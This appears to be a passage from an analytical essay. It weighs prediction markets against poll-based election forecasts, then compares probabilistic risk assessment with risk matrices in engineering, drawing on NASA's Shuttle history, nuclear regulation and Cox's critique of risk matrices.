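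The margin of error covers only random sampling variation, not the bias that can arise when pollsters reach an unrepresentative group of people. In the last three presidential election years, the average public poll overestimated the Democrats by two or three points, according to the statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Croucher (2026) consulted for *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*. Gelman tentatively suggests that the occasional voters whom pollsters struggle to reach leaned Republican in those years.

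Betting odds are prediction market prices, so 66 cents for a candidate implies a chance of about 66%.

A poll-based forecast also gives a probability, but a forecaster calculates it from polls. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, did this with almost every national presidential poll since 1952. They found that leads tend to shrink. Less than 40% of a lead typically survives from 200 days before the election, and about 80% survives from the last day. The chance of winning then depends on how the lead that remains compares with the usual size of the error:

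chance of winning = Φ(expected lead / typical error)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The table converts a 2-point lead, using errors assumed for illustration.

| | Last day | 200 days before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead in the polls | 2 points | 2 points |
| Share of the lead that survives | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expected lead | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Assumed typical error in the lead | 4 points | 10 points |
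| Expected lead divided by error | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Chance of winning | 66% | 53% |

The chance depends heavily on the assumed error. On the last day, assuming an error of 3 points would raise it to 70%, and assuming 6 points would lower it to 61%. Forecasters who read much the same polls can therefore disagree widely. Before the 2026 midterms, Nate Silver's site Silver Bulletin gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning the Senate, while The Economist's model gave them about an even chance, according to *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026).

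### The Iowa market against the polls

Polls estimate a candidate's share of the vote, while betting odds estimate the chance of winning. If a poll puts a candidate on 51%, the odds are 66%, and the candidate wins with 51% of the vote, the odds will seem more accurate to anyone who compares both figures with 100%, even though the poll was exactly right. Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this sort for the 2024 election in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* They compared Polymarket's daily price for a Trump victory with the average of that day's polls and judged the market superior, particularly in swing states. Trump won just under half of the national vote, so a poll that had him on 49% was nearly perfect, but it would seem less accurate than a price of 60 cents under this method.

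The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa opened in 1988, allow a fairer test. They include a vote-share contract that pays one cent for each percentage point of the vote a candidate wins, so its price is a forecast of the same quantity that a poll measures. Berg, Nelson and Rietz, in *Prediction market accuracy in the long run* (2008), compared the market with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer than the poll to the final split between the two main parties 74% of the time. It did significantly better in every election at forecasts made more than 100 days ahead.

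Erikson and Wlezien accepted the arithmetic but still thought the test was unfair, because a market price in May forecasts the November result, while a poll in May measures opinion at the time. If an incumbent leads 60–40 in the spring, anyone who knows the history of polling expects a closer result. So they converted each day's polls into a projected vote, basing the conversion only on polls from earlier elections, and compared the projection with the market price from two days after the polling ended.

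| What they compared with the market price | Average error, in points of vote share | Share of days on which the market was closer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest poll, unadjusted | 4.46 | 75% |
| Projection from the latest poll | 2.13 | 45% |
| Average of the past week's projections | 1.7 | 37% |

The market's average error was 2.41. Most of its apparent advantage over polls came from discounting early leads, which a reader of polls can also do.

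The gap was larger in the Iowa contracts that paid out only on the winner. Poll-based forecasts were closer to the outcome than market prices on 87% of days. During the 1996 campaign, the market gave Bill Clinton an average chance of about 71%, while the polls implied about 92%, and he won easily. Traders seem to have put too much money on long shots. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the hundreds of days come from only four elections, and days within one campaign are far from independent.

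*Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) examines election betting odds back to 1880. In the 14 elections before polling began, the final odds had a 0.96 correlation with the vote. In 16 elections between 1936 and 2008, the correlation was 0.65. The correlation for polls was about 0.9 over the later period, and the final odds added nothing to a forecast that already included the polls. When the polls were wrong, the bettors were too. In 1948 a contract on Thomas Dewey cost 89 cents, but he lost to Harry Truman.

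Those modern markets were small, and the Iowa exchange limited each trader to $500. The exchanges that became famous in 2024 handled billions of dollars.

### The 2024 election

*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts of the presidency, the popular vote, 15 competitive states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races from Polymarket and three poll-based models: Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and The Economist's. It rejected the usual score, a forecaster's average daily Brier score over the campaign, because that can reward a model for a mistake that happens to lean towards the eventual winner.

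Crane and Strumpf describe an episode of this kind at Silver Bulletin. After the Democratic convention, its model lowered Kamala Harris's poll numbers to allow for a temporary bounce. The bounce never came, so the model's estimate of Trump's chance of winning rose for two weeks and then drifted back. No market price moved the same way. Because Trump won, the higher estimates improved the model's daily score for those two weeks.

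Sethi and colleagues tested whether someone who trusted a model could have made money. Such a trader buys whenever the model's probability is above the market price, and should profit over many contracts if the model is better than the market. None of the three models beat Polymarket on the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. In an interview for Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling*, Sethi attributed Polymarket's weakness in those races partly to low trading, and said that "the jury is still out" on whether markets or models are better.

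Crane and Strumpf found much the same division, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. The table gives some of their average daily Brier scores for the last month of the campaign. The scores for the House districts cover only the last six days, because Kalshi had only just opened those contracts.

| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
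| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The first column is not decisive because it scores a single event. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5% over that month, while the models stayed near 50%. A forecast of 59.5% scores about 0.16 if Trump wins, and one of 50% scores 0.25. If Harris had won, they would have scored about 0.35 and 0.25, and the models would have done better. The battleground results add only a little evidence, because polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states.

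Gelman, who worked on The Economist's model, wrote in a blog post about the Sethi study that the whole campaign is a sample of one, no matter how long the daily series is. He expects markets to be better at handling one-off news, such as the talk that Joe Biden would withdraw, and models to be better at estimating how much a new poll should shift the forecast.

### Being right on 2,500 markets

In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets, not only those on the main races, on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. They checked how often the price on the eve of the election implied a better than even chance of the outcome that occurred. It did in 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that capped each trader at $850 a contract, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

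These figures don't compare markets with polls, and they are easy to misread. If an exchange lists ten contracts at 30 cents and three of the events happen, its prices are perfectly calibrated, but it counts as right only seven times out of ten. A Kalshi spokesman made this objection to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, arguing that calibration was the true test and that Kalshi was almost perfect on it. Clinton and Huang also used Brier scores, but most people quote the percentages.

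The exchanges also listed different kinds of contracts. Polymarket in particular had many on questions such as a candidate's exact winning margin, or whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that these were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang controlled for the type of event, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

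Clinton told DL News that he was less troubled by the exchanges' accuracy than by their inconsistency. They priced the same event differently, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. The prices of a Harris win and a Trump win should have added up to $1, since one of them was going to happen, but on 62 of the last 65 days they did not. Traders who were all reacting to political news should have closed such gaps quickly, so Clinton suspects that they were often reacting to one another.

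### The 2026 midterms

American newsrooms showed live betting odds beside their polling averages in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The day after the election, Williams (2026) reported for a Fox station in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that the markets had mostly done better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. That is a fairer comparison than setting a 51% poll share against a 66% market probability, but it treats a half-point poll lead as a firm prediction.

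The New York Times compared betting odds with poll-based forecasts. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes its conclusion that for most of the campaign the markets did no better than the forecasts. They pulled ahead only near election day, as polls and forecasts became outdated. Morris's *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) reports that the Times used Brier scores for individual races over the whole campaign. Morris's site came first in that ranking and sells its forecasts, so he has reason to advertise the result.

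He also points out that his site's forecast of who would control Congress was better than Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August. This is limited evidence because all 95 comparisons depend on the same two outcomes, one in each chamber. His site was more confident of a Democratic win than the market was, and the Democrats won. Its last forecasts gave them a 98% chance in the House and 79% in the Senate, compared with Kalshi's 94% and 75.5%.

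The markets missed badly on some races earlier in the year. Croucher reports that Kalshi gave single-digit odds to the candidates who won the Democratic primaries for Senate in Florida and for governor in Wisconsin. On the morning of Brazil's presidential runoff in October, both exchanges gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance of winning, and he lost by nearly 4.4 million votes. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi's co-founder wrote "5% is not 0%" after the Wisconsin result. She was right that one upset proves little, since events priced at 5% should happen one time in 20. Checking whether upsets happen too often requires counting all the contracts at each price, not just a few notable misses.

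### Thin markets and large bets

A market price can come from very little trading. Kalshi's 24 House district contracts drew $236,000 in total in 2024, or about $10,000 a district, compared with more than $200 million on the presidential contracts. Good Authority summarises the political scientist Andy Hall's warning that prices are easier to manipulate when little money is at stake. Hall imagines an unexplained jump in one candidate's price in 2028, with CNN covering it around the clock while the parties argue about whether foreign money caused it.

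Crane and Strumpf, like Sethi, attribute the poor House results to thin trading. But after accounting for the type of event, Clinton and Huang found that busier markets were no more accurate, so this explanation isn't settled.

Odds can be distorted even when people bet a lot of money. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined trades on the exchange Intrade during the 2012 presidential race. Undark reports that one unknown trader placed a third of the bets on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million in two weeks. The trader was either badly wrong or trying to make Romney's chances look better than they were, and no one could tell which from the price alone.

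In 2024 a French trader known as Théo held more than a fifth of Polymarket's contracts on a Trump victory. Sethi suspected manipulation but withdrew the suggestion when the trader's identity and motive became known. Théo made almost $50 million, and Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argues that he had made the price more accurate. But his bet and the losing bet on Romney each covered only one election.

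Limits on stakes would curb such traders, but researchers disagree about how much accuracy would be lost. Crane and Strumpf think that caps keep out the people who make prices accurate. Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86% male and half were under 30, which critics took as a sign of bias. However, traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of the areas where they lived. PredictIt, with its $850 cap, scored 0.219 on the presidency, worse than the uncapped exchanges but better than the models. But PredictIt came first in Clinton and Huang's count, which is evidence against Crane and Strumpf's view.

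The concentration of trading is itself a problem for anyone trying to check a price. In the 2026 congressional markets, 1% of accounts controlled 68% of the trading, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). Some of the recorded volume may not be real trading, since people can buy from themselves to make a market look busy. Sethi told Undark that this appears to be common on exchanges that use cryptocurrency, as Polymarket does.

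### Who uses the odds

Kalshi signed deals with CNN and CNBC within two days of each other in December 2025, the same week it announced a $1 billion investment. Yahoo Finance and Dow Jones have since made agreements with prediction markets too, and Dow Jones planned to carry Polymarket's data in the Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch. The Journal has still covered the markets critically. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Journal's report, three days before the midterms, on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

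Some analysts use betting odds without any deal. The journalist Matthew Yglesias writes in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* (2026) that he likes them as a "gut check" on the polls but doubts that they add much. The forecasting firm Decision Desk HQ included Kalshi and Polymarket prices in its 2026 model and said it received no payment for doing so.

Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 study by Diercks, Katz and Wright, which came out of Federal Reserve staff research, in which Kalshi's markets predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as Bloomberg's survey of forecasters. Those figures come out every month, so researchers can build up a track record much faster than they can with presidential elections. This does not mean that the Federal Reserve uses the market prices when it sets interest rates.

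The legal status of prediction markets in the United States varies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures exchanges, let the Iowa market and PredictIt operate on a small scale by telling them in letters that it would not act against them. Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates directly, could not list election contracts until October 2024. Polymarket moved its main platform offshore after settling federal charges of operating without registration. Many regulators still see the exchanges as gambling sites, and insider trading has become a particular worry. By November 2026 Kalshi had suspended six candidates for betting on their own races, and the Senate had banned its members and staff from trading on the midterms.

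### Accuracy, legibility and money

A newsroom choosing between the odds and a good poll-based forecast in 2026 would have had little reason to prefer either on accuracy until the last days, so it is not clear that newsrooms traded accuracy for legibility, or the reverse. The evidence against raw polls is much stronger, but a journalist can convert a raw poll into a forecast with a few lines of arithmetic.

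Which method is more legible depends on what the reader wants to check. A pollster can publish the questions, sample and weighting, and Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center, a large polling organisation, objected that betting markets lack this transparency. "Where's the data coming from?" she asked in her interview with Undark. Published methods don't guarantee that a poll is genuine, though. In October 2026, Wedgewood Polls admitted to inventing surveys that had already reached polling trackers and Newsweek.

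Betting odds give one probability that changes by the minute, which is simpler and suits a television screen better than a poll's 51–49 split with a margin of error. Sports betting has also made the format familiar to many viewers. This may be why newsrooms like the odds, but so far the only evidence is that the format fits. The commercial motive is easier to see, since exchanges need customers and a news channel that shows their prices all day is good publicity. Newsrooms have formally adopted the odds and journalists consult them, but nobody has shown that they change what a newsroom decides to report.

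Polls can also show what voters think about rents or immigration and why they are angry, whereas a contract on the Senate can at most predict which party will win it. Christopher Wlezien, who likes prediction markets, told Undark that it was "kind of funny" to compare a forecasting device with one that registers preferences. Several political scientists told Croucher that the odds are largely based on the polls, so a newsroom that cut its polling budget because it could use Kalshi's prices instead might make those prices less accurate. The New York bettors of the 1880s did very well without polls, but nobody knows whether today's traders could.

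## Risk matrices and probability estimates in engineering

Engineers who estimate the chance that a reactor will melt down or a spacecraft will break up may never see the accident happen, so they can't check their estimates against a track record, as election forecasters can within a couple of years. Arguments about accuracy in engineering are therefore mostly about how people arrive at an estimate.

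Engineers can assess risk by calculating a probability of failure from the failure rates of a system's parts, or by using a risk matrix, a coloured grid that rates each hazard by bands of likelihood and severity. The calculation gives more information, but the matrix is much easier to follow, so if institutions do trade accuracy for legibility, engineering should show it.

### From failure rates to a probability

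According to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) identifies what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. It produces a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage.

A hypothetical chemical plant needs electricity to keep a tank cool. A risk analysis begins with an *initiating event*, in this case a mains failure, which happens about once in ten years. An *event tree* then maps what could happen next, branching at each safeguard. The emergency generators either work or fail, and if they fail, the crew either restores the mains in time or doesn't.

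A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to its causes. The plant has two generators that share a fuel tank. Emergency power fails if both generators fail, or if the fuel is contaminated. If each generator fails to start 4% of the time and the fuel is bad 0.04% of the time, the chance of losing emergency power is about

0.04 × 0.04 + 0.0004 = 0.002

Suppose the crew is too late in a quarter of such cases. The analyst multiplies along each branch of the event tree:

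| What happens after the mains fail | Probability per year | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency power works | 0.1 × 0.998 = 0.0998 | None |
| Emergency power fails, crew restores the mains in time | 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.75 = 0.00015 | None |
| Emergency power fails, crew is too late | 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.00005 | Tank overheats |

The tank should overheat about once in 20,000 years if the generators fail independently, as 0.04 × 0.04 assumes. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* warns that two valves of similar design, with the same workload and environment, are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest. If the second generator fails a quarter of the time when the first one does, the chance of losing emergency power rises to 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.0004 = 0.0104, and the tank overheats about once in 3,800 years. The trees also show the plant's owner where to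 spend money. In this version, a second generator of a different make would help much more than cleaner fuel.

Nobody knows that the failure rate is exactly 4%, so a careful analyst gives each rate a range and carries the ranges through the calculation. The result is a statement such as "we are 99% confident that the rate is below one in 100". Every step is written down, so an outsider can in principle check it, but a real assessment is so much longer than this example that usually only another specialist can.

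A risk matrix leaves out most of this. A team picks a band for likelihood, such as "remote" or "occasional", and a band for severity, such as "critical", and the cell where they meet gives the colour. The team usually chooses the bands by judgement, after looking at test results and past experience. If "remote" means less than once in 10,000 years, the overheating tank is remote at one in 20,000 and would get the same colour at one in a million. The matrix would not show that improvement, even if the team had spent a fortune on it. A team that never drew the fault tree might also miss the problem with the generators.

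### Apollo's discouraging numbers

Engineers at Boeing and Bell Labs developed fault trees around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons, according to Boyer (2018), and NASA experimented with them on the Apollo moon programme. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one analysis put the chance of success at less than 5%. NASA's Administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. The head of Apollo reliability and safety decided that "Statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design was what reduced risk.

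The estimate was also far too pessimistic. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the moon did so, and all seven crews came home. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, attribute the error to analysts who were unsure of the failure rates and used pessimistic values for each subsystem instead of their best guesses. These errors multiply across subsystems. If 100 parts must all work and each fails one time in 1,000, the whole machine works about 90% of the time. If the analyst cautiously assumes that each part fails one time in 100, the figure drops to about 37%.

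The Administrator therefore had a good reason to distrust the method as well as a political reason to suppress it. Jones stresses the fear of alarming the public, while Paté-Cornell and Dillon stress that wrong results discredited the method. NASA's guide to probabilistic risk assessment allows for both when it calls the early estimates "disappointingly low (and suspect)". Neither account describes an agency that preferred a method because outsiders could follow it. A large part of the problem was that Congress could easily understand a 5% chance of success.

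NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis instead of probabilities. Engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and the worst result of each failure. On the Space Shuttle, a part was "Criticality 1" if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle, and "Criticality 1R" if the vehicle could be destroyed only when the part's backup failed too. Parts in either class that engineers could not design out went on a Critical Items List, and NASA could fly with them only if managers signed a waiver. The agency also used risk matrices to choose which technical problems to tackle first.

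The lists were useful, and an assessor needs something like them before drawing a fault tree. But criticality describes only how bad a failure would be. A Criticality 1 part that almost never fails may be less dangerous than a pair of unreliable parts that back each other up and tend to fail together.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In one case, outsiders still wanted numbers. The Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe carrying plutonium that an accident could have scattered, so NASA had to estimate the chance of losing the vehicle. According to Jones, the study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about one launch in 40, and NASA then "decided to assume" one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000. The Air Force remarked that the study had disregarded the failure data it collected, apparently because the sponsor wanted it to. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis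 and put the probability of a booster failure at one in 100,000.

A booster failed on the Shuttle's 25th flight, in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at roughly one in 100, and managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

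Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature designs, and that great care might bring it just under one in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be close to 1.

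He found a similar spread in estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman's own method was rough but open to inspection. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one unexpected problem. A mission ran each engine for 500 seconds, so he put the chance of such a problem at one in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems NASA already knew about.

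The Shuttle flew 135 times and broke up twice, or about once in 68 flights. The chance of losing two or more would have been 39% at the engineers' estimate of one in 100 per flight, and about one in a million at the managers' one in 100,000. The engineers were clearly right, but the Brier score, the usual measure of forecast accuracy (lower is better), barely shows it. Forecasting a 1% risk before every flight would have scored 0.0146, and forecasting 0.001% would have scored 0.0148. Both forecasts are nearly right on the 133 good flights and almost completely wrong on the other two. The score is therefore close to useless for rare disasters, and an agency that watched only its successes could have gone on believing the managers' estimate for years.

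The managers' figure had no fault tree behind it, though it looked like the result of a probabilistic assessment. Early Shuttle studies had to use the opinions of NASA's own experts as data. Those experts estimated the chance of a booster failure at one in 100,000 without any systematic analysis, so only the resulting number was legible.

The written safety case for the Shuttle's booster also had faults. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster's segments, and hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) examined the 1982 document that justified flying with the booster as designed. The 1982 document listed ten flight motors without a failure, eight test firings without a leak, and successful tests of 1,076 joints on the Titan III, a rocket whose joints were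 presumably similar. It left out the erosion on the Shuttle's second flight, a failure in a burst test and the differences between the two rockets, and nobody updated it as more damage appeared. The argument was easy to follow and would have convinced an outsider who didn't know what was missing.

Managers also treated the O-ring erosion as reassuring. The worst damage had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to claiming the same safety factor for a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. Engineers design bridges not to crack, so a crack means the design has failed, even if two thirds of the beam is intact.

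### NASA's slow return

After the Challenger accident, NASA reviewed every failure analysis, and the number of critical items rose from 2,369 to 4,686. The National Research Council thought the longer list could make things worse, because the rules treated all the most critical items alike and managers would spend their attention on extremely unlikely failures. It recommended using probabilistic assessment to set priorities, but warned against letting numbers override sound engineering judgement.

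Many people at NASA still resisted. Paté-Cornell and Dillon list three objections: full assessments were expensive, the money might do more good if NASA spent it on stronger parts, and Bayesian probabilities, which combine data with expert judgement, were too subjective. The last objection is odd, because NASA had been accepting risks based on managers' judgement. Where to spend the money was a fair question, but answering it required some estimate of which parts were most likely to fail.

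The question came up again with Galileo, because its launch approval required an independent assessment. That study put the chance of a Shuttle failure at about one in 78, but still concluded that the plutonium posed little risk to the public. The launch went ahead despite an estimate that would have horrified the Apollo managers. A broader study in 1995 gave a range from one in 76 to one in 230. These figures agree fairly well with the Shuttle's final record, although by then the analysts had dozens of flights to learn from.

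A study of the Shuttle's heat shield in the early 1990s shows what a probability model can add to a part-by-part list. The analysts found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors could look at those first. They also noticed that insulation coming off the external fuel tank could hit the tiles. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles, and the lists did not connect the two. In 2003 foam from the tank struck the wing of the Shuttle Columbia, and the crew died when the heat shield failed on re-entry. The analysts had not predicted that impact, but they had published a description of the mechanism, and foam had continued to fall off the tank.

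Although NASA now had probability estimates, they did not always change its decisions. The General Accounting Office's *Space Shuttle* (1996) found that ten years after Challenger, NASA still relied mainly on qualitative methods because of cost, a shortage of expertise and limited data. NASA (2004) set formal requirements for probabilistic assessment across its programmes the year after the Columbia disaster.

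### The nuclear regulator

American nuclear regulation began with rules that anyone could check, an approach that *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls deterministic. The NRC listed accidents that every plant must withstand and required safety systems that could cope with each one even if a component failed. An inspector can see, for example, whether a plant has a backup pump. The rules provide much less information about which accidents are likely, or about several things going wrong at once.

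The NRC's first probabilistic assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, estimated how often reactors would have serious accidents and concluded that the risk to the public was very small. Critics attacked the study, and an outside panel under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of its general method but found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty of its estimates. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped supporting its main risk estimates, though it did not reject the use of fault trees.

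Two months later the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then the regulator had used probabilities only in specialised areas of licensing, such as the chance that an aircraft or a tornado would hit a site. Both of the main investigations recommended wider use of probabilistic assessment. By 1991 the NRC had published a much improved study of five plants, and in 1995 it announced a general policy of using PRA more in all its work, as far as the data and methods allowed, and in a way that "complements" the deterministic rules.

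Seventeen organisations commented on the draft policy, six of them power companies, and twelve, including utilities, explicitly backed more use of the method. Utilities stood to gain because a calculation showing that a rule did little for safety could help to remove it. One commenter worried that the policy leaned towards deregulation, and another that it would add more rules. A third wanted binding standards for the assessments because plants were doing them inconsistently, while a fourth wanted analysts to keep some flexibility.

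The regulator limited its use of probability estimates. It would not grade a plant's violations by probability alone or use its overall safety goals to decide individual licences. It answered complaints about uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) by saying that the gaps in knowledge "are not created by PRA, but are often exposed by it". The old rules had dealt with the same gaps by adding extra margins, which made the gaps harder to see.

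The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) found that the agency had not revised the statement since 1995, and Coyne (2024) describes continuing work on the necessary data and tools. Still, nuclear regulators adopted the less legible method faster than NASA and seem to have let it affect more decisions. A regulator has to defend its rules to companies that want fewer and critics who want more, while NASA was mostly assessing itself. That would fit Porter's account of the Army engineers, who turned to explicit calculation under attack. But both agencies took probabilities seriously only after a famous accident and an outside inquiry, much as one of the intelligence officials in Samotin's interviews expected of the spy agencies.

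### How a matrix can rank hazards backwards

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that organizations used matrices to assess terrorism, highway construction, climate change and company-wide risks. Standards such as the American military's had encouraged their spread, but hardly any research had checked whether they improved decisions. Cox then used mathematics to work out what they can and can't do.

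A simple risk matrix might plot likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, with each axis split at 0.5. The cell that is low on both is green, the cell that is high on both is red, and the other two are yellow. Expected loss is likelihood times severity.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Colour | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | Green | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yellow | 0.18 |

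A manager who follows the colours will deal with B first, although A has the higher expected loss. The colours are certain to rank two hazards correctly only when one is red and the other is green, because every red hazard has an expected loss above 0.25 and every green one has an expected loss below that. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, a quarter are red and a quarter are green, so only one random pair in eight contains one of each. The hazards in the other pairs either share a colour or may be ranked wrongly.

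Dividing a risk matrix into more cells helps less than one might expect. Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%.

Real hazards are also not spread evenly. Minor accidents tend to be common and terrible ones rare. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75:

| Likelihood | Severity | Colour | Expected loss |
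| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Yellow | 0.065 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Green | 0.141 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Yellow | 0.090 |

On this line every green hazard has a larger expected loss than every yellow one, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random than following the matrix. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this.

Cox also proved some rules for colouring a grid, with the modest aim that every red hazard should be worse than every green one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains them for project managers. A yellow cell has to separate red cells from green ones. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, expected loss would rise along it, so a hazard just inside the green cell at the high end would be worse than one just inside the red cell at the low end. Nor can a red cell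 lie in the lowest band of likelihood or severity, because some hazards there have an expected loss of almost nothing. A designer who colours "very rare but catastrophic" red, out of understandable caution, can therefore no longer guarantee that every red hazard is worse than every green one.

These results assume that expected loss is the right measure. A regulator could reasonably think that one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one each, and would then want some rankings that Cox counts as errors. But the matrix's ranking of hazards A and B would still be wrong, because A is more severe and has the larger expected loss.

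Reversals also occur with real standards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's, based on the military standard MIL-STD-882C, in which the matrix ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

### How people use matrices

The arithmetic works only if people put each hazard in the correct cell, and often they don't. In 2013 David Ball and John Watt found that different assessors gave the same leisure and travel hazards vastly different ratings. The ratings still varied after the assessors had plenty of time to reflect and learn. The differences came partly from people's general beliefs about the world, so defining terms like "unlikely" more precisely would not eliminate them.

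In two online experiments with about 2,700 people, published in 2021, Holly Sutherland and colleagues at Cambridge found that risk matrices did not always convey information better than plain text. Many real matrices have bands that grow by multiples, so that one step up means an event is ten times as likely. Readers understood these matrices better when the labels made the jumps clear, but clearer labels did not change their preference for making an accident less severe over making it less likely.

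Practitioners have heard these criticisms and mostly keep their matrices. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts much of Cox's analysis but argues that a matrix keeps a workshop focused, adds some consistency, summarizes complicated information, and starts a discussion that may be more useful than the rating. A workshop takes an afternoon, while a full probabilistic assessment can take years. Talbot also complains that the critics study a poorly defined matrix in isolation from the information people feed into it, and so learn nothing about how people use matrices in practice.

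The strongest defence of risk matrices is that engineers often lack data. If an engineer knows only that a failure is unlikely, "unlikely" is an honest answer, while 0.0003 claims precision the engineer doesn't have. NASA's estimate of one in 100,000 supports this, since it was far more misleading than the word "remote" would have been. Cox's example gives exact values for hazards A and B, and a team that had those values wouldn't need a matrix. But a matrix's colours don't show how uncertain a rating is. A well-understood hazard and a pure guess can both be yellow, whereas a probabilistic assessment can give the guess a wider range. The General Accounting Office pointed out that both kinds of method rely on expert judgement, so a matrix only makes that judgement harder to inspect.

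Some critics would keep the risk workshop but stop rating the risks. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, advises people to map out accident scenarios and check that the safeguards work instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, which amounts to drawing an event tree without the numbers. But Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that organisations also use the grid to justify a proposal or to show that a control has reduced a risk. For either purpose, a square that has changed from red to yellow is more convenient than a list of safeguards.

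Nobody has shown that these workshops lead to better decisions than a simple ranked list would. Defenders can point to experience but no controlled comparison, and critics have shown that matrices can mislead but haven't measured how often they do in practice.

### Where standards ask for them

Matrices are now part of official procedure in many fields. The current American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, still has one that plots severity against probability, and the resulting risk level helps determine how senior an official must be to accept the risk. Because it can change who makes a decision, the matrix is more fully adopted there than most of the court scores were. The international standard IEC 31010 lists the matrix among dozens of techniques for assessing risk. Some AI developers sort risks into similar tiers.

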